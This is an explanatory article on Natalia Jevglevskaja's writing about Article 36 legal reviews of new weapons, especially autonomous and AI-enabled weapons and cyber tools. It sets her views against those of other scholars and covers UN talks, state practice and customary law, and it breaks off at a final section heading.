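# Natalia Jevglevskaja on the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapons

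## Who Jevglevskaja is and what Article 36 requires

Natalia Jevglevskaja is an international lawyer who works on weapons review, a state's legal check of a new weapon before its armed forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts, requires this check. She has written about what the duty involves, the small number of states that carry it out, and the problems that autonomous weapons and cyber tools cause for reviewers.

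As of December 2026, Natalia Jevglevskaja's UNSW profile lists her as an Honorary Lecturer in law at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales) and a Director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. She studied law in Heidelberg and Utrecht and completed a doctorate at the University of Melbourne in 2018. Before moving to Sydney, she was a research fellow at UNSW Canberra, which teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy. She revised her dissertation into a book, *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021), for which she interviewed legal and defence officers in eleven countries and spoke to people with first-hand knowledge of the treaty's drafting, including the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. She also works on financial data, chiefly Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets customers share the data that companies hold about them. In 2024 and 2025 she was a co-investigator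 in ASIMOV, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that aimed to build quantitative benchmarks for how ethically difficult a planned use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to operate in it.

### Why the duty exists and where it came from

Treaties ban some weapons outright, such as chemical and biological ones, and restrict the use of others. Jevglevskaja notes in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most weapons in any arsenal are covered only by general rules, above all the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. These rules are abstract, so someone has to work out whether they prohibit a particular munition, given its fuse and blast radius. Article 36 gives that job to the state that wants the weapon. *Article 36* (2021), the book's second chapter, develops the point that the provision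 is procedural. It requires states to find out whether another rule bans a weapon, but does not ban any weapon itself.

In *Legal Review of New Weapons* (2021), an article on the origins of Article 36, Jevglevskaja concluded that the duty did not grow slowly out of older treaties. She examined 13 earlier instruments on weapons, beginning with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small explosive projectiles, and found that none of their mechanisms resembled Article 36. The drafting ran through a conference of government experts in 1972, a 1973 draft by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977 that produced the Protocol. The official records of that conference don't show unequivocally why states wanted the provision, but she thinks they contain enough to identify Germany and the United Kingdom as the key states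 behind it. German military regulations in force since 1961 required weapons to be developed in line with existing law, and she thinks these "might well be" the model for Article 36.

Unlike Jevglevskaja, Russell Buchan, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, treats the St Petersburg Declaration as already containing a duty of legal review (*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, 2026). In the Declaration's closing paragraph, the parties reserve the right to come to a further understanding when science improves the armament of troops. Jevglevskaja's account fits this text better, because the paragraph plans for states to negotiate later and does not oblige any one government to examine its own weapons. The difference has some legal weight because a rule that recurs in successive treaties is easier to present as custom, and custom would bind states that never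 joined the Protocol.

### The elements of Article 36

Article 36 is a single sentence, and its drafters defined none of its key terms. For each phrase, Jevglevskaja starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, compares how states that conduct reviews do so in practice, considers scholars' suggestions and the drafting papers, and then proposes a reading. In his foreword to her book, the retired British military lawyer William Boothby defends this attention to practice by arguing that states will adopt a review system only if they can understand the obligation in a way that makes realistic sense.

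The duty applies to each "High Contracting Party", meaning every state that has joined the Protocol. There were 174 at the time of the book, and only about twenty were known to carry out reviews. The wording does not exempt a state that buys all its weapons abroad.

The Article 36 duty applies at four stages: the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon. A state that builds its own missile must review it during study and development, when engineers can still change the design if lawyers object. For a state that buys the finished missile, the duty begins at acquisition. A government that first reviews a weapon just before fielding it has started too late, and Buchan points out how demanding this duty is.

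At whatever stage the review takes place, the reviewer must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". If every use would be unlawful, the state may not field the weapon. If only some uses would be, the reviewer can approve it with conditions, for example that troops must not fire it into towns.

The Protocol does not specify who conducts the review or what form it takes. Jevglevskaja concludes in *Interpretation of Article 36* (2021), the fifth chapter of the book, that states need no permanent review body, though a state that regularly develops or buys weapons must have a coherent internal way of examining them. Buchan agrees that an ad hoc committee or a single official can conduct the review, and he would even accept a battlefield commander. In his view, whoever does it must have the legal expertise and understand the weapon well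 enough to follow the test results.

#### What counts as a weapon, means or method

The review covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Means are weapons and other equipment that forces use to cause harm in war, and methods are the ways they use them. States define these terms differently. Some reviewing authorities rely on intuition, some use long definitions, and some treat weapons as one kind of means. Jevglevskaja finds that their practices share a focus on harm. In *Same but Different* (2024), a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point, she wrote that all states that conscientiously conduct reviews examine capabilities "designed or intended" to have the effects that the law of armed conflict seeks to limit, namely death or injury to people and damage to or destruction of objects.

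Whether an item counts as a weapon depends on what it is for, not on its label in a procurement catalogue or how severe the harm is expected to be. Jevglevskaja declines to use the word "lethal", although it is part of the official term in UN discussions of autonomous weapons. A device designed to injure without killing is still a weapon under Article 36, and it may well kill someone even if its designers did not intend it to. On this reasoning, a rubber bullet would need a review as much as a rifle round.

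Her book reads Article 36 slightly more broadly than the post does. In its fourth chapter, *Interpreting Article 36* (2021), Jevglevskaja argues that the provision covers technology designed "or, in certain circumstances, used" to injure people or damage objects. If the definition covered only the designer's purpose, an army could turn a civilian tool against people without reviewing it. Including every harmful use would be too broad, since a soldier can hurt someone with almost anything, and the phrase "in certain circumstances" leaves the exact line to judgment.

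She also reads "method" broadly, to include the way troops use a particular weapon and the tactics, techniques and procedures that a force resorts to "on a structural basis". That qualification seems to exclude a commander's one-off improvisation.

Jevglevskaja reads "new" as covering both state-of-the-art technology and anything new to a particular state's arsenal, so a forty-year-old howitzer needs a review when a country buys it for the first time. An existing weapon also becomes new if someone adapts it in a way that changes its use or effects. An army that fits explosives to a surveillance drone has a new weapon, even if it has flown the drone for years.

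#### Which law the reviewer applies

The reviewer measures the weapon against the Protocol and "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state. Two states can therefore review the same weapon and lawfully reach different conclusions. A party to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines must reject such a mine, while a state outside that treaty must still test it against the rules that bind it. Everyone accepts that the reviewer must apply the treaties and customary rules of the law of armed conflict that bind the state.

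Scholars disagree about whether Article 36 also requires states to review weapons under human rights law. Jevglevskaja considered the rights to life and health and the ban on torture. She concluded that adding them to the review was unlikely to give people more protection than the law of armed conflict already does, and saw no sufficient reason to include them. Buchan wants reviewers to cover every body of international law that binds the state. The wording of Article 36 supports Buchan, since "any other rule" contains no exception for human rights treaties. Jevglevskaja's objection is about how much the extra work would achieve, and it is strongest for weapons that troops will use only in combat. It looks weaker for equipment that soldiers also carry when they police a crowd or guard detainees, where human rights law often sets stricter limits on force.

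#### How far the provision reaches

Jevglevskaja bases the main claim of her book on these readings: Article 36 is broad enough to cover a wide range of emerging military technology, and flexible enough for each state to adopt a process that suits its own organisation. She does not think it needs replacing because of AI. But its reach depends on how states choose to interpret it, a problem she illustrates with cyber operations.

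The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Lawyers disagree about whether destroying data alone counts as an attack, for example when malicious software erases a country's pension records but leaves every computer working. If a government decides that it does not, Jevglevskaja argues, some cyber capabilities will fall outside the review requirement however devastating their consequences. The same open wording that lets a reviewer include a new kind of drone therefore also lets a government leave out a cyber tool. She adds a practical reason to review such tools anyway, which is that when a legal concept no longer fits the technology, the law will change only if states see the need, and without thorough reviews they may never notice it.

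### An ordinary review and the presumption of compliant use

The procedure is fairly straightforward for a simple weapon such as a new infantry rifle. The reviewer first looks for a specific ban and finds none on rifles but some on ammunition, such as an 1899 declaration that prohibits bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. The reviewer then applies the general rules, reading the ballistics and medical data to see whether the rifle and its standard round cause injuries out of proportion to any military purpose. The reviewer also checks accuracy tests to see whether a soldier can aim the rifle at a particular target, because a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is indiscriminate by nature. A conventional rifle passes, perhaps on condition that the army issues only certain cartridges.

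All of this concerns the rifle's built-in characteristics in its normal or intended use. Reviewers deliberately leave out the most obvious danger, that a soldier may shoot a civilian with it. A weapon can be misused in more ways than anyone could list in advance, as Jevglevskaja explains in her Lieber Institute post, so the law allows the reviewer to presume that the user will obey targeting law. This is called the presumption of compliant use. Without it no weapon could pass review, since any weapon can be used against innocent people.

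Targeting law is the set of rules for individual attacks, and it has three main parts.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Soldiers who have surrendered or whom wounds have put out of action are not lawful targets.
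- Proportionality: an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call the attack off if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

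None of these can be settled in a ministry years before the battle. Suppose a rifleman sees a figure on a roof holding something long, who may be a sniper or a man mending the tiles. Shooting the sniper with an approved rifle is lawful, but shooting the man mending the tiles with the same rifle is a grave breach of the law. Proportionality is harder still, because it requires people to weigh lives against a military gain they can only estimate, and both can change within minutes.

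Commanders have legal help with such judgments. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise military commanders on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol and on what to teach the troops. This leads to the traditional division of labour, in which the weapons reviewer decides whether the armed forces may have the rifle, and under what conditions, and the Article 82 legal adviser helps the commander decide how to use it in a given operation.

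Legal writers have mostly treated Articles 36 and 82 separately, and Jevglevskaja wrote the book partly to examine them together. The division between them holds only as long as a person who knows the situation decides on each attack. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know when or where it will strike. This undermines the presumption that the weapon will be used lawfully and brings questions of targeting law back into the Article 36 review. Jevglevskaja expects such technology to erase the boundary between the two articles entirely.

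## How she would review an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon

Jevglevskaja's main text on reviewing these weapons is *Same but Different*, a Lieber Institute post that began as a talk at an Israel Defense Forces conference in 2023. The post is short and raises more difficulties than it resolves. Chapters 8 and 9 of her book cover autonomous weapons and cyber tools. In her account, the reviewer still identifies the object, picks out the law and weighs the evidence, as in an ordinary review, but each step involves more.

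### Deciding what to review

An autonomous weapon system is harder for a reviewer to delimit than a rifle, partly because states have not agreed on a definition and partly because one machine can have several autonomous functions. Some of these, such as steering a vehicle, locating gunfire or diagnosing the vehicle's faults, can operate without harming anyone. Since Jevglevskaja ties the review to harm, her main legal concern is autonomy in detecting, classifying, selecting, tracking and engaging targets.

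She warns against reviewing only that software and the munition it controls. A program may recognise tanks correctly, but the shot may still miss because the platform is unstable or the sensors give a poor picture. She would therefore review any hardware or software component that may affect the operator's ability to use the weapon lawfully. Buchan similarly asks whether the component is an "integral element" of the weapon. He cites the Dutch and Swiss position that a review of a missile system must consider its targeting sensor. He also treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as a single weapon, because it identifies and intercepts incoming rockets in one continuous process.

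There is more disagreement about whether to review decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but leave a person to decide whether to attack. Jevglevskaja thinks it may be "cavalier" not to review them, because the reviewer needs to know that the operator could use the whole system discriminately. She is most concerned about cases where several programs perform separate but connected tasks. If one labels a bus as a troop carrier and another ranks it as urgent, the operator who gives the final approval may see only a high-priority military target.

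The contrary view is that whether this software needs review depends on how a state has scoped its reviews, so a state that reviews only weapons can leave it out. The United States reviews "weapons or weapons systems", and a 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system to components that directly injure or damage. There is also a practical case for some limit, since modern forces use software for almost everything and have few reviewers.

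For parties to the Protocol, though, the text supports Jevglevskaja's view, because Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. The United States has not joined the Protocol and is freer to choose. Buchan adopts a common definition of "means" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A 2022 post on the ICRC's blog gives mine-clearance vehicles as an example. Buchan would exclude software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. He would include Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to mark suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the output of both. Israel has not joined the Protocol either, so including these systems in the definition doesn't establish that Israel breached Article 36.

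Jevglevskaja's harm-based definition fits Lavender less well, since the software produces only a list of names. To bring it into the review, she needs either Buchan's broad reading of "means" or an argument that the software is part of the weapon it serves. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja (a co-author of Jevglevskaja's) warn in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that an overly legalistic approach to whether a review is required may make reviews less useful. They suggest looking at whether international law regulates what the software does.

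### Bringing targeting law into the review

Jevglevskaja no longer presumes that a weapon will be used lawfully when the weapon is autonomous, because its operator may not know when or where it will strike. She says the reviewer must therefore assess in advance whether its use would comply with targeting law, and restrict the weapon wherever that is in doubt.

She states this as a general rule, but how far it applies depends on how much the operator knows. An operator who checks a square kilometre of open sea and then sends a munition to search it for ten minutes can still judge most of what the law requires, but not one who releases the same munition along a busy coast for a week. A reviewer could therefore restore part of the presumption by limiting the area and duration of each mission.

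*Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2021), the book's eighth chapter, adds that machine learning requires a new understanding of how to translate targeting law for autonomous systems. In his Australian National University thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Damian Copeland proposed a way to do this through an extra step called the functional review. He concluded that the traditional review is insufficient because it does not consider targeting rules in detail.

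Copeland sets out the step in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The reviewer takes each function that targeting law regulates, such as classifying a vehicle as military, and identifies the rule that governs it and the standard the system must meet. Testers then run the function in realistic scenarios that vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation, and the reviewer uses the results to decide how much human control the function needs. A system may pass in only some settings. The Australian Defence Force, where Copeland was a colonel, added the step to its internal review guide and in March 2024 planned to trial it over the next 12 to 24 months. In November 2024, Jevglevskaja was on the panel that launched his book on the method, in the Law and the Future of War webinar *A functional approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

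### The fishing boats

Jevglevskaja gives the example of an autonomous system that engages hostile vessels on the basis of defined characteristics. In testing, it identifies friendly fishing boats as hostile because they share some of these characteristics. The reviewer learns that the characteristics do not reliably separate the two kinds of vessel, at least in the test conditions. The main rule at stake is distinction, because a fishing boat is ordinarily a civilian object. The duty to verify targets before an attack also matters, because the system's classification is poor evidence of what a vessel is.

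She suggests that the state could restrict the weapon by adding a friend-or-foe identification system, which typically relies on friendly craft answering a coded signal, or by requiring a person to intervene before any engagement. The identification system would protect the friendly boats in her example, provided they carry the equipment. But the principle of distinction protects civilian boats of every nationality, including the enemy's, and a crew from a neutral or hostile country would have no code to send. Human intervention would protect those boats too, as long as the communications link holds and the person has better information than the weapon's own label. A reviewer could also confine the weapon to waters without fishing traffic.

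The reviewer would still be uncertain how many mistakes are too many, because targeting law sets no acceptable error rate. Suppose the system recognises every warship and wrongly flags only one fishing boat in 200. On a patrol where it meets two warships and 400 fishing boats, it will flag, on average, two warships and two fishing boats, so half of its targets will be civilian. On a patrol where it meets no fishing boats, the same software will make no such mistakes. The reviewer can't tell from the error rate alone how dangerous the weapon is to civilians, because the danger also depends on which vessels the weapon meets.

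### Judgments that depend on context

Testers can score how well a weapon recognizes warships, because a vessel either is a warship or isn't, but they have no set of correct answers for scoring proportionality judgments. Jevglevskaja writes that compliance with targeting law requires "complex qualitative, context, and value-based judgments", and she sees this as the fundamental challenge of bringing compliance into the review. She gives no method for making such judgments early, but points to the power to impose restrictions.

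Buchan gives the reviewer a more modest role. He describes the review as a "dyadic", or two-part, process in which the reviewer sets legal limits and guidance and the commander applies them on the battlefield. His example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse in rough conditions. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in suitable conditions. He takes a similar approach to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes. Since striking a home creates an obvious risk to families and neighbours, he thinks the review must require commanders to estimate civilian harm carefully before each attack and prompt them to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

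Buchan's arrangement works well when a commander decides shortly before the strike. It is weaker for a system that searches for days, because the commander completes the checklist at launch and a ferry may come alongside the target on the third day. A reviewer cannot determine in advance whether that attack would be proportionate. She can only let the weapon attack without human approval where the question rarely arises, such as open sea with no civilian traffic, and require approval or prohibit its use elsewhere.

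The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36* (2016), thinks lawyers are mistaken to bring targeting law into a weapons review. He argues that states define weapons as things people use, so a machine that decides whom to kill without meaningful human control is no longer a weapon under Article 36 and is closer to a "robo-combatant". He also argues that distinction and proportionality are rules for human fighters, and that applying them to a machine would implicitly accept it as a combatant. In his view, international law does not allow machines to be combatants, however well they perform. He compares them with child soldiers, whom states may not recruit even if the children can follow the laws of war.

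The comparison is a good argument that a high test score doesn't make a weapon lawful. But Chengeta's definition of a weapon is hard to reconcile with existing practice, because states regulate landmines as weapons even though a mine explodes without anyone deciding at that moment whom to kill. His definition would also exempt the systems that most need scrutiny from the only treaty procedure that obliges states to examine them. Jevglevskaja's wording avoids part of his objection, because she asks whether the operator can use the system in compliance with the state's obligations. The rules still bind people and states, and the machine's performance is evidence of whether those people can obey them.

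### Testing a system that learns

Even well-chosen restrictions depend on good evidence, for which Jevglevskaja relies on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. This technical work shows whether a system performs as designed and as needed. A learning system may change after it passes its tests, whereas a rifle will behave much the same months later. She expects most trouble from systems that can acquire new behaviours as well as improve existing ones. For example, a gun that learns to aim further ahead of a moving truck has improved an existing behaviour, but one that starts firing at vehicles it used to ignore has acquired a new behaviour that nobody tested.

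Buchan adds reasons to distrust good results even before the system changes. Developers can't always explain why a neural network, the software behind much modern AI, produced a particular output, so a system that has been good at telling soldiers from civilians may have succeeded more by luck than design. The training data may be biased or incomplete. An enemy may alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. Buchan wants technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defensive use or direct human control, or reject it. The state may be unable to get some of the necessary evidence, since Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent manufacturers from sharing performance data.

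### When a change needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so someone has to decide when a learning system has changed enough to count as new. Jevglevskaja tentatively suggests that a legal adviser near the fighting could approve minor or gradual adjustments, including software updates that keep the system's behaviour within the scope of the previous review. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) likewise suggests that a field review could assess small operational changes by building on the reviews done before the weapon entered service.

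If a change is substantial and alters the effects the system was designed to produce, Jevglevskaja sees limits to what an adviser in the field can do. The adviser may not have the manufacturer's documentation on how the system performs, or access to specialists in software architecture and algorithmic assurance (checking that an algorithm behaves as intended). She also admits that in an emergency there may be no time to involve the permanent review body, and she does not resolve that conflict.

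Her description of a substantial change is too narrow if read alone. After an update, the maritime system might still disable ships as its designers intended, with the same effects, but classify more fishing boats as hostile. The limit she sets for minor updates covers this case, because the new behaviour goes beyond what the reviewer approved.

Buchan thinks a weapon needs a new review when there has been a "material" change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not need one, but turning software that defends a state's own network into software that pursues attackers on the attackers' own networks would. He rejects the view that states must review AI-enabled weapons continuously. Copeland wants a governance stage that monitors a weapon's legality throughout its service. Copeland has the better case for a learning system, because it can change materially without anyone ordering the change,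 and a state that isn't monitoring it won't know that a new review is due.

Reviews in the field can also come too late to satisfy Article 36, which is preventive and names four stages that all come before a weapon is in use. If a weapon learns a new behaviour in combat and a lawyer examines it a month later, the force may already have used an unreviewed capability for weeks. Periodic reviews can satisfy the provision only if each one covers the system's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next. Engineers would therefore have to restrict the learning. For example, they might let the system improve its aim but prevent it from learning to fire closer to civilians than the last review assumed. Lawyers could also have to review hundreds of diverging versions of one weapon, since each unit may learn different things from its own missions.

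### Why she expects Articles 36 and 82 to merge

If the boundary between Articles 36 and 82 disappears "entirely", as Jevglevskaja predicts, the reviewer and the commander's legal adviser will work on the same problem at different times. The reviewer will take on targeting questions that used to belong to the adviser, and the adviser will start to approve modifications that used to go back to the reviewer.

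Recent proposals in the US Army support her prediction. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025), the military lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising them. Troops then need a software update, sometimes within hours. Under Army policy, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the earlier legal opinion, and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think that office can't keep up. Among other reforms, they propose that legal advisers in combat units carry out preliminary reviews and that theatre-level lawyers check modifications to a system whose basic version has already passed review.

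"Entirely" still looks too strong. A unit's adviser will rarely have the test data or the engineers, and in McKee and Colclough's first proposal final approval still goes up the legal chain. Jevglevskaja also treats the two legal duties as separate. In *Weapons Reviews under the System of AP I* (2021), the book's seventh chapter, she accepts that an Article 82 legal adviser can sometimes carry out an ad hoc review, but concludes that a state does not satisfy Article 36 simply by providing such advisers. Its procurement agencies, above all, must know that the review is required. An adviser who first sees a system when it arrives at the front can't influence its design or stop the purchase.

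### The cyber tools that escape review

The merger has gone furthest with cyber tools, which operators often build for one target and modify frequently. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano report in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that Germany reviews cyber means while planning an operation and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. They suggest this as a model for AI.

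In *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities* (2021), the ninth chapter of her book, Jevglevskaja finds that reviewing cyber tools raises the same problems as reviewing autonomous weapons, including how to apply targeting law, when a tool counts as new and when testing can help. A narrow reading of "attack" can also keep a cyber tool from being reviewed at all.

Article 36 does not use the word "attack", but the word matters because, as Buchan explains, lawyers widely understand a weapon as an instrument for conducting attacks, and the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Suppose a state builds autonomous malware that spreads through an enemy's banks and locks every account, so that people can't buy food or medicine, but damages no equipment. On a narrow reading of "attack", using the malware involves no violence, so there is no weapon to review,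 while a small bomb that destroys one bank branch needs a full review. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand in support of a wider reading, under which some operations that disable systems or delete data are attacks.

The broad definition of "means" that brings Lavender into the review closes only part of this gap. Malware that blinds an air-defence radar directly helps the attacking force, so it would count as a means of warfare even if nobody called it a weapon. The banking malware might not, because it harms civilians without adding much to what the force can do in battle. The dispute also extends beyond the meaning of "attack". When Jevglevskaja wrote her book, a number of governments in UN cyber negotiations still rejected any application of the law of armed conflict to cyberspace. A state can review the banking malware without waiting for agreement, by adopting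 the wider reading of "attack" or by making such reviews national policy.

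## How few states review weapons, and what she proposes

As far as anyone outside government can tell, most states do not review even conventional weapons such as rifles, let alone malware. When Jevglevskaja wrote her book, she used several kinds of evidence to identify at least twenty states that had a review process or had officially confirmed one.

| Evidence for including the state | States |
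|---|---|
| Confirmed a review mechanism to the ICRC by 2006 | Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Jevglevskaja interviewed its reviewers | Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland |
| Stated in UN talks on unexploded munitions that it respects Article 36 | Argentina, Denmark, Mexico |
| Stated in UN talks on autonomous weapons that it complies or conducts reviews | Finland, Israel, Italy, Russia |

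The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, which leaves 18 of its 174 parties, or about 10%, that review weapons. She cites other estimates of 15 to 20 states, with the caveat that many more may rely on other governments' reviews. Those are a poor substitute for a state's own review because, for example, an American review of a landmine would not apply the mine-ban treaty, which the United States has not joined.

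The evidence is much better for some of the twenty than for others. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on replies to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Denmark published its regulation in 2018. A post on field-modified weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) lists Australia and Canada among the states with formal mechanisms. Rain Liivoja reports in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* that Finland has formalised its procedure and France has issued instructions for reviews. Israel has presented its approach publicly, and Jevglevskaja spoke to the Austrian reviewers. For Argentina, Italy, Mexico and Russia, she relies mainly on what their governments told other states. A diplomat's assurance that a country complies with Article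 36 doesn't show who reviews its weapons or whether they have ever rejected one.

In her 2024 Lieber Institute post, Jevglevskaja put the number of states that conduct reviews at "about 20" and named Türkiye as a third non-party that does so. She doesn't make clear whether the figure includes the three non-parties, so the share of parties could be between 10% and 11.5%. There seems to be no newer full count. Buchan wrote in 2026 that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, but he took the figure from a 2019 article. Liivoja says Estonia also has a formal procedure. Adding Estonia and Türkiye to Jevglevskaja's original list gives 22 states, of which 19 are parties, or 11% of all parties.

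The share of new weapons that undergo review is probably higher than that, since the list includes several of the largest arms producers, though not China or India.

### The growing place of reviews in UN talks

In March 2019, Jevglevskaja attended a session of the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Delegates mentioned Article 36 so often, she wrote, that a lay participant could easily think most of the states there conscientiously reviewed their weapons.

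Five years earlier, when the UN discussions began, hardly anyone had mentioned reviews. Liivoja, who has taken part in the Group's work on academic and government delegations, explains that many governments were wary of them at first. The states most enthusiastic about reviews also firmly opposed new binding rules, so support for reviews sounded like a claim that existing law was enough. He thinks states don't have to choose between reviews and new rules, because reviewers would also have to apply any new treaty their state joined. If states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, for example, someone would still have to work out whether a particular weapon was unpredictable.

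The Group's texts on reviews have become more detailed. A guiding principle that states endorsed in 2019 largely repeats Article 36, but it begins "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", which made it acceptable to states outside the Protocol. In its 2023 report, the Group added that reviewers should consider an autonomous system's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of target. The Group's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 also covers later modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

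Under that draft, states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". This wording is odd for parties to the Protocol, who are already legally obliged to conduct reviews. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, made this objection in *Box IV*, its March 2026 statement to the Group. It asked for binding rules and for the deletion of "significant", which it thought would invite overly permissive readings. A more charitable interpretation is that the draft leaves Article 36 as it is and recommends reviews to states that aren't parties to the Protocol.

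The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the report's description of an autonomous weapon could widen the scope of Article 36 reviews. The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. On Sari's reading, that wording left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The adopted description covers weapons and components "operating together", so it may include any sensor or program that can feed into an autonomous attack. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this. The description does not amend the Protocol, and governments can still read Article 36 more narrowly. A state that followed the wider reading would have to review networks whose parts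 change from one mission to the next, which would be difficult for governments that do not yet review single weapons.

States are not close to agreeing on a new treaty duty either. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a review conference in November failed to open treaty negotiations.

### Whether customary law binds the other states

When Jevglevskaja wrote her book, 22 states were outside the Protocol, among them the United States, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and Türkiye. They would still have to review their weapons if Article 36 had become customary international law, which binds states through general practice accepted as law. Some scholars believe it has. Jevglevskaja argued against this view in 2018 and complained that its supporters had not analysed the evidence. She makes the same case in chapter 6 of her book, *Weapons Review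 Obligation under Customary International Law* (2021).

She starts from the usual test for custom. State practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform", a standard the International Court of Justice set in 1969, and states must follow the practice because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). A customary rule identical to Article 36 would therefore exist only if nearly all states reviewed new weapons, means and methods from the earliest stage of acquisition, and did so because they believed the law required it. She finds no evidence of this. Perhaps one state in nine reviews weapons at any stage, which is clearly not extensive practice.

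*Opinio juris* is also hard to find. A party to the Protocol that reviews its weapons may simply be obeying the treaty, so its conduct is weak evidence of a separate customary rule. Buchan calls this the Baxter paradox. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, there are few outside it whose behaviour could show that the rule exists independently.

The practice of those few states therefore matters a great deal, and it supports Jevglevskaja. The United States requires reviews under Defense Department policy. It told SIPRI that it considers them "a best practice" but that customary law does not require them as such. Israel also reviews weapons and calls reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, but it does not call them a customary duty. The Group's 2019 principle is newer, but it is weak evidence of *opinio juris* because it refers back to whatever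 obligations each state already has. After states endorsed it, the United States repeated in the Group that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

On a narrower view, custom requires a state to review a weapon only before fielding it. The *Ukraine Symposium* post cites William Boothby, who wrote the foreword to Jevglevskaja's book, and the *Air and Missile Warfare Manual*, an expert restatement of the law, in support of a customary duty narrower than Article 36. A duty to review before fielding would be easier to prove, because its supporters would not have to show that states start reviewing during study and development. Jevglevskaja rejects this duty too, for lack of both practice and *opinio juris*. Her count also weakens the case for it, since she includes every state known to review weapons, however late in the process.

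Defenders of a customary duty could reply that a state that neglects to review its weapons breaches the rule rather than disproving it. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice accepted that a customary rule can exist despite imperfect practice if states generally treat departures as breaches. But this reply is fairly weak, because there is little sign that governments accuse one another of failing to review weapons.

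If Jevglevskaja is right, customary law does not require a state outside the Protocol to check whether a new weapon is legal, though the state still must not use one that is indiscriminate by nature. The United States could then end its review policy without breaking customary law.

#### The argument from common Article 1

The ICRC and Buchan derive a duty to review weapons from another source, Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and Buchan takes this duty to extend to the whole law of armed conflict. He reasons that a state must therefore keep its forces from fielding weapons whose use would always break that law, and restrict those whose use would sometimes break it. It can do neither without examining the weapons first. The ICRC stated in 2019 that the requirement to review new weapons "also flows from"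 common Article 1.

Jevglevskaja replies that it would be "fallacious" to treat this duty as identical to the one in Article 36. Buchan quotes the word and agrees. The duty he derives from common Article 1 is narrower than Article 36 because it begins only before fielding and covers only the law of armed conflict.

Her reply does not defeat this narrower duty. The United States and Israel are parties to the Geneva Conventions, so Buchan needs only a sound reading of a treaty they have accepted, not proof that most states review weapons out of a sense of legal obligation. The weak point in his argument is that common Article 1 sets a goal and lets states choose how to reach it. A government could claim to meet it through training, rules of engagement and legal advice to commanders. That answer is plausible for a rifle, but much less so for an autonomous weapon, which the commander's lawyer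 may have to judge without test data.

### Why states do not review weapons

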